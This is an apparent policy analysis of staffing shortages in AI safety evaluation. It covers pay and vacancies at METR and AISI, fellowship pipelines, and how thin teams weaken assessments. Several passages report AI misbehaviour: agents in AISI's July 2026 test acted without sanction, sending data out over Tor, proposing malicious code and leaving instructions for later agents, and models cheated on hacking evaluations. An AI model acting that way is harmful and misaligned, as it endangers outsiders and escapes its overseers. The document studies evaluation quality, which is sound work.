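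### A profession with frameworks and still short of experience

Cybersecurity is closer to AI assurance than aviation or medicine is, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. Unlike AI assurance, it has many certificates and established frameworks that employers can use to define roles and skills, such as the American NICE framework and the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework.

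Employers still report a shortage of cybersecurity staff, according to a 2026 survey by SANS Institute, a training company, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem*. Experienced professionals were the hardest to recruit, and senior posts took the longest to fill. Employers said poorly defined career paths made hiring and retention harder, and relatively few had a clear route for progression. Time and money were the main obstacles to training. Nearly three-quarters of employers said AI had influenced the make-up of their teams, mostly by automating routine work, but few had cut staff.

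This is some evidence that a competence framework doesn't create experienced people. It lists what a senior engineer should know, but somebody still has to give juniors the work that teaches it. MATS found the same gap in AI safety. Still, the SANS survey can't show that frameworks are useless, because many employers have only recently adopted them and the shortage might be worse without them. SANS also sells security training and certification, so it benefits from reports of missing skills. The survey summary doesn't give the number of respondents.

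Another result is more encouraging for people who want to change fields. When hiring, employers ranked technical capability above work experience and gave priority to skills that candidates could demonstrate. If AI evaluators did the same, an engineer without a recommendation from someone in the field could still show their skills by taking a test.

### Which skills transfer

The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a UK professional body, lists three kinds of competence: assessment skills (such as risk analysis, auditing and presenting findings), knowledge of the technology and its regulations, and the ability to stay independent. A safety engineer from another industry would bring the assessment skills and the habit of independence to an AI developer, but would have to acquire most of the knowledge of AI and its regulations.

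| Skill | What carries over to AI | What the engineer would still have to learn, or the field to invent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | Working out systematically how an accident could happen | How models behave and what attackers do with them |
| Independent review | Asking for missing evidence and resisting pressure from a project team | What evidence a developer is able to produce |
| Written argument | Explaining why the evidence supports the claim | How much a test is worth if the model may have recognised it |
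| Reliability statistics | Stating how uncertain a figure is | Failure rates that survive a new model or a new attack |
| Certification | Tracing each requirement to the evidence for it | An agreed standard to certify against |

Hazard analysis is probably the most valuable of these. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an engineer diagrams who or what controls each part of a system. The engineer then asks what would happen if each control action were missing, taken when it shouldn't be, taken at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

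In AISI's hacking test of July 2026, one control action was cutting off the test machines' internet access, which AISI had not done. An engineer using STPA would have had to write down the question of what could happen if nobody cut the connection, and someone would then have had to answer it. The engineer could ask this without knowing how a language model works, but would need to know a good deal about recent models to predict that a faulty prompt could lead an agent to attack strangers. Without that prediction, a busy team might have dismissed the question.

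Failure-rate data are much harder to transfer. Under one route to compliance with IEC 61508, a manufacturer can use field experience to show that a device is reliable. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, that this takes 30 million hours of operation across at least 10 applications. A thousand devices running continuously would reach that total in 3.4 years.

If a device runs for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10 million hours. This holds only if the device's future operation resembles its past operation, as it usually does for a pressure transmitter. A popular AI model would reach 30 million hours in 30 hours if a million people used it at once, but a single new jailbreak can change its failure rate overnight, and the developer may replace it within months. Lundteigen warns that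 a software upgrade can make earlier data invalid even for industrial devices, and frontier developers upgrade their models routinely.

A car maker can look up how much assurance a braking system needs in ISO 26262, and an aircraft software company can do the same in DO-178C. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough. An engineer who has spent twenty years showing compliance with DO-178C may have little practice in deciding what a standard should require. Engineers who wrote the standards, or assessed systems that the standards didn't fit, would be better recruits.

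Hiring people who are used to being the expert also carries a risk. The 61508 Association warns that those who take on work beyond their experience are often unaware of what they don't know. A senior nuclear assessor could easily approve an AI test without suspecting that the model had looked up the answers online. Pairing that assessor with a younger AI evaluator would reduce the risk, and each would teach the other, but it would take some of the evaluator's time at first. Career changers' accounts offer only a few hints about how long the assessor would need before working alone.

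### The reply that every industry started without standards

Supporters of this view can answer that the older industries once lacked the same things. The UK built its first reactors before it had any licensing law, and passed one in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. In functional safety, IEC says that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. As systems became more complex, designers had to pay much more attention to failures that people build in, including software errors and mistakes in the specification. Such failures don't occur at a steady rate that an engineer can measure in advance, and neither do most failures of an AI model.

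The evidence was thin then as well. An influential study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive covered just 34 incidents involving control systems. It attributed about 15 of them (44 percent) to the specification, and found that more than 60 percent of the failures were in the system before anyone switched it on. These findings persuaded engineers to check specifications more carefully without waiting for precise failure rates.

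This reply is more convincing about method than about speed. IEC 61508, the standard that grew out of the concern with software, appeared at the end of the 1990s. The IET published a detailed code of practice on competence in 2015. The 61508 Association says many people found it daunting, and the IET followed it with a simpler guide in 2022. Frontier developers have released several new generations of models in less time than passed between those two documents. The older industries also learned a great deal from fatal accidents, and the purpose of assurance for the most capable models is to avoid learning that way.

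Developers could copy the rules on staffing without waiting for a technical standard. Conditions 12 and 36 have the same wording in ONR's current guides as in its 2017 handbook, and they have lasted partly because they contain nothing about how a reactor works. With the staff it has today, a developer could list the roles that affect the safety of a release, decide how many people each one needs, and record who is qualified to fill them. The first version would contain a lot of guesses, but it would be the first document, public or private, showing how many assurance engineers the company is short of.

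## What pay, vacancies and applications show

Labour-market figures can help to show whether experienced people, funded posts or supervisors are scarce. If experienced people are scarce, pay should be rising and funded posts should stay open for a long time. If posts are scarce, many qualified people should be applying for few openings, and employers should have little reason to raise pay. If supervisors are scarce, senior posts should be hard to fill while many capable juniors compete for few openings.

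None of these figures can reveal a safety shortfall at a developer that never creates the posts it needs.

### Pay

In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. In August 2026 it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The bottom of the range rose 81 percent and the top 38 percent in a little over two years.

The two jobs aren't the same, though. The scientist was to design experiments that would make METR's tests more accurate, while the 2026 recruit runs the tests on new models, checks and explains the results, and improves the software. The research engineers of 2024 may be a closer match. METR offered them $180,000 to $420,000, and on that comparison the top of the range rose by only 20 percent. In 2024 METR was also willing to pay up to $555,000 for someone to lead the building of evaluations, so the top of its overall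 pay scale may not have risen much.

The bottom of METR's pay range rose by at least 59 percent on either comparison. METR may be paying more for the same kind of person, or it may have stopped advertising for less experienced people, which would fit the hyper-selective hiring that MATS found. Either way, METR doesn't seem to have plenty of suitable candidates. In its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says it might pay "much higher" than the stated range for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

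Working conditions matter as well as pay, and METR has become less flexible about remote work. One of its earlier research posts, which offered up to $276,000, was open to remote workers. In its 2026 advertisements, METR asks technical staff to be in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, although applicants can say if this is a problem. METR can probably sponsor visas, but many experienced engineers elsewhere won't move to California for any salary in the range.

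Competition for staff has increased across the industry, so METR's pay rise is weaker evidence of a shortage in assurance than it would be if pay for other technical work had stayed flat. Anthropic said in its prospectus that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic pays staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026 for a researcher on its Preparedness team, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

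If assurance experience were much scarcer than general engineering experience, it should pay better, but these ranges don't show that it does. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, also from August 2026, offers $328,000 to $579,000, about 15 percent more at both ends than METR's range for running evaluations. These comparisons may understate the scarcity, though. Some people accept lower pay because they care about safety, and a developer might otherwise have to pay them far more.

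Advertised pay also leaves out equity, which at a developer can be worth more than the salary and which METR can't offer. METR's range for running evaluations looks slightly better than OpenAI's for the Preparedness post only because equity isn't counted.

AISI's pay shows much less about the market, because an employer with a fixed scale can be very short of people without raising pay. The scale is therefore no evidence that AISI finds people easily. An advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* at the institute gives a scale from £65,000 at level 3 to £145,000 at level 7. Base salary stops rising at level 6, at £68,770, and an allowance for technical talent makes up the rest. AISI also contributes almost 29 percent of base salary to a pension, which adds about £20,000 at the top level. IBTimes UK converts the bottom of OpenAI's range to £233,000, about 40 percent more than AISI's top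 level with the pension included.

### Advertised posts

Some advertisements don't correspond to a vacancy. On October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, four of which were only expressions of interest, which let people put their names forward in case a suitable post opens. The other four were for an engineering lead, a workstream lead, a senior software engineer, and research engineers or scientists to join a red team, which tests systems by attacking them.

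An expression of interest can also conceal a real vacancy. One of the four was for a research director, and the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes Yarin Gal as the former research director. The institute may well have been looking for a successor, and employers often fill posts at this level through personal contacts.

Dividing the number of AISI advertisements open on a typical day by the number posted per day gives the average time each stays up. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of the job board run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counted 215 AISI posts between March 2023 and March 2026, or about six a month. If that rate continued and four real vacancies is typical, the average advertisement stays up for about 20 days.

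That estimate rests on a single day's listings, and AISI may take much longer than 20 days to fill a post. It closes applications on a fixed date, such as September 30 for *Control Red Team*, whether or not it has found anyone. METR instead leaves listings open, and its *Member of Technical Staff*, posted on March 10, 2026, was still up on June 12. That listing merged advertisements for several kinds of researcher, and METR could have hired five people from it without taking it down, so no one job may have stayed empty for the full three months.

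The most direct evidence of a shortage would be how long it takes to fill a senior post after approving it, but METR and AISI don't appear to publish this. METR had about 20 people in late 2024, according to METR's *Technical Recruiter*, and 35 in August 2026, which is growth of nearly 40 percent a year. The recruiter was to be the first METR employee to work on hiring full time, so some of METR's earlier difficulty may have come from having too few people to do the recruiting.

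The evidence on how much experience employers ask for is better. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) took 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on June 17, 2026. Only 6 percent, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's job board had a nearly identical share of early-career roles. The supervision account predicts this, but so does the scarce-people account, because employers who easily fill their junior posts will mostly be advertising senior ones.

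The classification of roles by seniority is fairly crude. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts a role as early-career if its title contains a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the description asks for no more than two years' experience. Words such as "manager", "chief" and "lead" mark a role as senior, so a chief of staff counts as senior but a research engineer with ten years' experience may not. The analysis of 3,654 postings found that only 8.6 percent of leadership posts had research among their main skills, and 2.9 percent had software engineering. Many of the senior vacancies at safety organisations are probably for managers who do no hands-on technical work.

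*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from 80,000 Hours, shows a different pattern. Most of the AI roles posted on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years' experience, and fewer were for beginners or people with more than nine years. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Someone with four years' experience is junior to 80,000 Hours but would be too experienced for an early-career role in the snapshot. According to both sources, complete beginners have few openings, and advertisements understate the demand for senior people. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, though they may not have set aside the money to do so.

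Anthropic had more than 600 open roles in the autumn of 2026. This shows that the company could get many new posts approved, but not that it wanted assurance engineers, since nearly a third of its open roles in Epoch AI's earlier count were in sales and related work. Over three years, 80,000 Hours listed 253 posts at Anthropic that it considered relevant to AI safety or security, fewer than half the number open that autumn. Across six AI companies, nearly half of such posts required information security skills, so even this narrower count may include many jobs that do not involve testing models.

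The evidence from the evaluators leans towards a lack of people for senior posts. METR has money and offers pay close to that of developers, yet it has been recruiting continuously. AISI's few real vacancies were also mostly for senior people. The evidence is much weaker for the developers, because their advertisements don't show how many assurance posts managers refused to create.

### Applications for junior places

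Most applicants without experience compete for fellowships, which combine a research project with supervision. MATS, one of the largest of these programmes, publishes unusually detailed figures. Its applications grew by 52 percent between summer 2025 and summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The table combines the application figures with the numbers of fellows and mentors from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

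| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed applications | 1,454 | 2,210 |
| Fellows | 98 | 120 |
| Fellows as a share of applications | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mentors | 57 | 100 |
| Fellows per mentor | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Many rejected applicants may not have been ready, so they should not all be counted as wasted engineers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* allows a rough estimate of how many were ready. It follows 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, excluding duplicates. An AI system checked whether they met a minimum standard, and 1,991 did. MATS then used AI-generated scores to reduce the group to 804, few enough for mentors to review. Mentors invited 519 of these to a test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

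The 63, one for every two offers, are the clearest cases of good applicants without a place, because at least one mentor or research group ranked each of them. The true number is probably higher, since mentors with one place have little reason to rank ten people. If everyone invited to a test or interview was good enough, 393 good applicants missed out. So MATS probably turned away between 63 and about 400 capable people, far fewer than the 2,077 who received no offer.

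MATS's own research suggests its selection process is not very precise. In an analysis of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. Some of the people MATS rejected would therefore have done as well as those it accepted. But mentors rate only the people who get in, nearly all of whom scored well enough, so the results are weak evidence about applicants with very low scores.

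Adding up the applications to different programmes would count many people more than once. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's account of a season of applications, recommends spending time on the MATS form because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can copy their answers. Many people also reapply in later years. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2 percent of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Some had probably become better candidates, but others may only have learned how to fill in the form.

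People who complete a fellowship seem to find work fairly easily. MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. More than 80 percent of the first Astra fellows have full-time jobs in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25 to 50 percent of Anthropic fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. The stipend of $3,850 a week is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, more than Anthropic would probably need to pay if any junior candidate would do.

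These rates describe people the programmes had already selected from a large pool, and some would have found jobs anyway. They also cover all safety work, not only assurance. Still, they suggest that there isn't a simple surplus of trained juniors. Most rejections seem to happen earlier, when people compete for their first supervised place.

At the junior level, the figures suggest a shortage of places rather than people. Mentors found hundreds of applicants good enough to test or interview, but only 126 received an offer, and there were very few direct openings for beginners. Together with the evidence on senior posts, this is roughly the split between junior and senior hiring that the supervision account predicts.

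MATS's figures on mentors fit that account less well. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice the 57 who took part. A year later MATS had 100 mentors, 75 percent more, but each had fewer fellows on average. At the 2025 ratio, they could have taken about 172 fellows, 52 more than MATS planned for, and the 63 people on the waiting list would have more than filled those places.

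Money may have been part of the reason. MATS currently gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, so 52 more fellows would cost about $2.2 million before housing, food and travel. MATS may also have turned some volunteers away because they weren't good enough, and several mentors may now share one fellow. None of this would help METR much in the short run. A researcher who has time to mentor one fellow for a summer may not have time to supervise a new employee for years, and an employer that hires that fellow still needs someone to check their work.

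## How thin staffing affects the quality of an assessment

If METR and AISI can't fill their senior posts, or if developers never create enough of them, assessments will probably get worse. This is hard to show because nobody has published a comparison of the same assessment done by a small team and a large one. The evidence consists of faults that developers, evaluators and outside reviewers have found in real assessments. The people who report these faults rarely blame a lack of staff, so it helps to ask whether another experienced engineer, with the same deadline and access to the model, would probably have prevented each one.

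### What the EU expects of an evaluation team

The European Union has set out what it considers an adequate team in its Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. They can also comply by other means, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the official requirements for the most advanced models.

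The Code requires the team that tests for a particular risk to combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant subject, such as biology or hacking. Qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. If the field is new, work in another field with "directly transferable knowledge" can count instead. A developer could therefore hire part of its team from aviation or computer security and still comply.

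The team also needs enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. The developer has to pay for engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem weaker than it is. However, the Code's only requirement for the number of people is "adequate staffing". This is much vaguer than the UK's nuclear rules, which require a company to explain how many people it needs. A developer that uses external evaluators may also rely on the evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff.

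Developers generally have to use qualified external evaluators as well as their own team, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. But if a developer searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens this requirement without delaying the release, whereas the shortage of notified bodies delayed medical devices.

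The regulator also needs experienced people to judge whether a developer's staffing was adequate. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted the chapter said its AI Office needed many more highly qualified staff. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Missing tests and weak elicitation

An overstretched team can save the most work by skipping the tests for a risk entirely. xAI's missing data on whether its models could do AI research may be an example. The Future of Life Institute recommends that xAI build a substantial safety team and, separately, that it test for more dangers. The institute doesn't say that the lack of such a team caused the gap, though the lack probably contributed, since somebody has to run each test. But the institute also found no procedure at xAI for using worrying results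 in deployment decisions, so another test might not have changed any release.

Teams also have to replace tests that have become too easy. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model solved nearly all of the Cybench hacking puzzles when given 30 attempts at each. The company said it could no longer use its existing hacking tests to track progress and was prioritizing harder ones. It didn't mention a lack of staff, but more engineers would probably have helped, because Anthropic could see scores rising from one model to the next and someone could have started on the harder tests earlier.

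Evaluators also had trouble eliciting the full abilities of the same model, Opus 4.6. An experimental scaffold more than doubled its score on one automated test related to AI research, so the standard scaffold had shown less than half of what the model could do on that test. Another test measured whether the model could take harmful one-time actions at the most effective frequency. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi points out that elicitation on this test was poor enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative. Again, nobody blamed staffing, but building a better scaffold takes skill and time, and a larger team could have tried more scaffolds.

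Some elicitation problems are much easier to fix. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For one test, a task on RNA sequences, Anthropic told human participants to spend at most two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources.

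A million tokens cost about $50, so Anthropic could have run the task with ten million tokens for about $500, without hiring anyone. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. If a developer keeps the limit low, its test is weak however many people work on it.

### What careful checking finds

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how much checking a test can need. In each problem, a model has to fix a fault in real software and pass automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in total.

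OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what a second check found in February 2026. This time OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems.

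Most of these faults caused the tests to reject correct answers. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a model that fixed the software using any other function name would fail. In another, the description covered one software fault, but the tests checked whether three had been repaired.

The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole set. If none of these could be solved fairly and the other 418 were sound, a perfect model would score about 84 percent without cheating. The best models already scored 80.9 percent, so there was almost no room to measure improvement. Some of their successes were also unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes from training.

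Anyone who relied on the scores could have underestimated or overestimated a model's ability, and OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework. But three experts looked at every problem in the first check, so it is difficult to call that check thinly staffed. OpenAI attributes the faults to the difficulty of writing tests that accept every correct answer and reject every shortcut.

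More reviewers might still have helped. If each independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing a subtle fault, three reviewers all miss it 22 percent of the time, and six all miss it 5 percent of the time. The engineers in 2026 also knew where to look because a strong model had failed repeatedly, an advantage that extra staff couldn't have provided two years earlier.

The router fault in the Zero Energy network, which AISI disclosed in December 2026, made that test easier. Mathur reports that the models had a head start, although they still had no login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

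Thin staffing does not convincingly explain this error, since AISI had five months and help from outside specialists. A design review can easily miss a mistake in how someone later configures one machine. One more engineer might have found the mistake by trying to reach the internal services from the models' starting point before the first run, but AISI already had enough people to run that test if someone had thought of it.

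The disclosure is still useful because it lets readers work out which conclusions hold. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run on the same network, presumably with the same head start, so the test is good evidence that the newer models are much better at this kind of attack. It is weaker evidence about whether they could break into the network from outside. AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and test both starting positions in the next version.

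Help Net Security lists other limits that AISI published with the result. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well with its virtual machines. A larger engineering team could probably deal with some of these limits.

### Unread logs

AISI's incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when nobody reads the logs soon enough. According to AISI, the agents took unsanctioned actions between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the logs within minutes, quickly found malicious code that an agent had proposed to an open-source project, and ended all the runs within an hour.

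Someone reading the logs earlier could probably have stopped the behaviour sooner and might have prevented some of the 19 actions that AISI counted. One agent had left public messages with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. But July 25 was a Saturday, so catching the behaviour that day would have required a weekend rota or a monitoring program.

AISI attributes the delay to the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation, and doesn't say it was short of staff. It is now building a monitor that can block an agent's action as it happens. This should work better than having someone read logs all weekend, though an engineer still has to build the monitor and decide what it should block. AISI is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

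If nobody reads the logs, scores can be wrong even when nothing dangerous happens. A week before the incident, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Conclusions that rest on a few people

Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of Mythos 5.1 helping with chemical and biological weapons depended mostly on experts who tried to get useful help from the model. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says there may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but urged the company to recruit more experts. They didn't say why it had used so few.

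Three experts is a small sample. If a developer picks *n* experts at random and none of them finds the model seriously useful, then with 95 percent confidence, the share of all such experts who would is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For three experts, that limit is about 63 percent.

| Number of experts, none of whom finds the model useful | Highest plausible share of all such experts who would |
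| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |

Developers choose their experts deliberately, and a good expert can explain why a model's advice would fail, which is much more useful than a yes or no. But if the three chemists had similar training, they could all have overlooked the same thing. This is probably the clearest case in which more experienced people would have strengthened an assessment, whether or not Anthropic could have found them.

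Anthropic also relied on a small group to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could do this with existing or near-future tools, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

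A shortage of people probably doesn't explain why the survey was so small, since a company of Anthropic's size could have asked a hundred employees. Asking more of them would have helped less than the table suggests, because they used the same model with similar tools and talked to one another, so their opinions were not independent. They were also judging a model that their employer wanted to release.

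A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the evaluators' report on Opus 4.6 before the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Internal review can catch weak arguments, but the reviewers work for the developer.

Anthropic gave outside groups an early version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as what the model might do on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological abilities. The reviewers of that decision found this highly concerning. They cited a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on an earlier Anthropic risk report as an example of what an outside group could do. If SecureBio could have done the same for Mythos 5.1, the review was missing because of Anthropic's choice or schedule, not a shortage of outside reviewers.

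### How much labour could improve METR's estimate

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model failed too few tasks to show where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the estimate as about 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

More hard tasks would narrow the interval. If the uncertainty came entirely from having too few of them, the interval's width would be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Four times as many tasks near the limit of the model's ability would then roughly halve the interval, to about 8 to 28 hours. The halving is measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits figures that range from seconds to days.

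METR measures how long each task takes by timing human programmers. If it added 40 tasks averaging 80 hours each and had three programmers complete each one, the work would take 9,600 hours. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, this would cost $480,000, slightly less than the highest salary METR advertised in August 2026.

The programmers' fees are therefore affordable, but Lee doubts METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on a single task, since many would have to leave their jobs. METR's own staff would also have to write the tasks, check that each has a solution and make sure the automatic scoring is fair. The SWE-bench audit suggests this takes great care.

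METR measures how long one person needs to complete a task, so hiring more people would not make each task quicker to time. A 160-hour task takes one programmer four weeks of full-time work, and METR can't divide it among four. It can, however, time people on the task before the next model arrives.

A narrower interval would still describe only the kind of work METR tests, which is self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. In most jobs, people depend on colleagues, change their goals and sometimes disagree about whether the result is good. Lee points out that employers struggle to judge even human workers on work like this, so METR can't simply hire someone who knows how to score it.

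Even with extra tasks, METR would also have to decide how to count cheating, which made a large difference to its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. More people could read the logs and identify the cheating more reliably, but that wouldn't resolve how to count it. So more expert labour could remove much of the statistical error in the estimate for Opus 4.6, but little of the uncertainty about what the estimate means for real work.

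### When the deadline is too short

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI says it has since begun requiring an alignment evaluation before anyone uses a model inside the company. In the summer of 2026, it also published preliminary findings on Astra's hacking abilities before the model's release. These are real improvements, but they don't show that testers get more time.

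By early 2026, Anthropic was under similar pressure. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that only a month or two passed between its releases and outside testers got only days. That is far short of the 20 business days in the EU Code, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic's own staff had more time, because they tested several versions of the model during training.

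In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that teams on short schedules might accept code changes they don't fully understand. A model with harmful goals could then influence the tests meant to detect those goals.

Opus 4.6 helped repair some of the software used to test it for dangerous goals. Anthropic thought the risk from this was small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had such goals. This reasoning is a little circular, since some of that evidence came from the software the model had helped repair. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who credits Anthropic for the disclosure but calls for independent evaluators with real authority.

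The disclosure is the closest any of these developers comes to admitting that its evaluation team was overstretched. Anthropic mentions only time pressure, but more staff can partly make up for a lack of time. With additional experienced engineers, it could have had a person review every change the model made without extending the schedule.

Adding engineers can't make every deadline achievable, though. In the earlier example, the hypothetical company's assessment needs 120 person-weeks. Suppose three of those weeks are steps that must be done in sequence, such as reading the first results before choosing the next test, and that engineers can share the other 117. With *n* engineers, the assessment takes 3 + 117/*n* weeks. Twelve engineers need nearly 13 weeks, and 24 need about 8. To finish in four weeks (20 business days), the company would need 117 engineers.

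Engineers can start work on an assessment before the new model exists by writing risk models, building test networks and debugging the software, provided that they aren't still busy with the previous model. A team that runs out of time in the final month may have been short of people six months earlier. If so, developers that complain about a lack of time and evaluators that complain about a lack of staff may partly be describing the same problem.

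### When outsiders can't get the model

Extra staff don't help an evaluator that has no access to the model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had not taken part in testing an Anthropic model before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

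Anthropic said that only some US organisations had access to the model. METR was one outside tester, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a British government statement from earlier that month saying AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both accounts can be true if US authorities had finished testing Astra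 first.

AISI's staffing doesn't explain why it couldn't test Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, the institute had about 100 employees, and in April it published its findings on an earlier Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced that model. The newspaper describes CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, as smaller and less well funded, with about $10 million for the year. If American reviews replaced British ones, a smaller staff would do the work.

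The dispute seems to have eased in October, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that Narayan didn't name all of them. AISI's access is still voluntary, so a developer or the US government could withhold the next model too.

Even when AISI has access to a model, its researchers don't receive information about how the developer trained it. This makes it harder to tell whether the model has seen the answers to a test, as GPT-5.2 had with some SWE-bench problems. More staff could search the model's output more thoroughly for signs of this, but the developer could settle many such questions by checking its training data.

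### What nobody yet knows how to measure

AISI expected the Zero Energy network to remain unsolved by any model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, Engadget reports. A bigger team could have built a harder network, but a team of any size would be unable to prove that a model has no better attacks than the ones it used.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty assessing the risk from biological weapons. Opus 4.6 still made critical errors in an expert trial, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's next danger threshold. But it described this conclusion as less clear than it would like. It had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack, what abilities they would need and how those abilities would translate into real harm, partly because it couldn't get some of the information. Evaluators with security clearance could help get that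 information, but they couldn't help with questions that nobody has answered, even in classified research.

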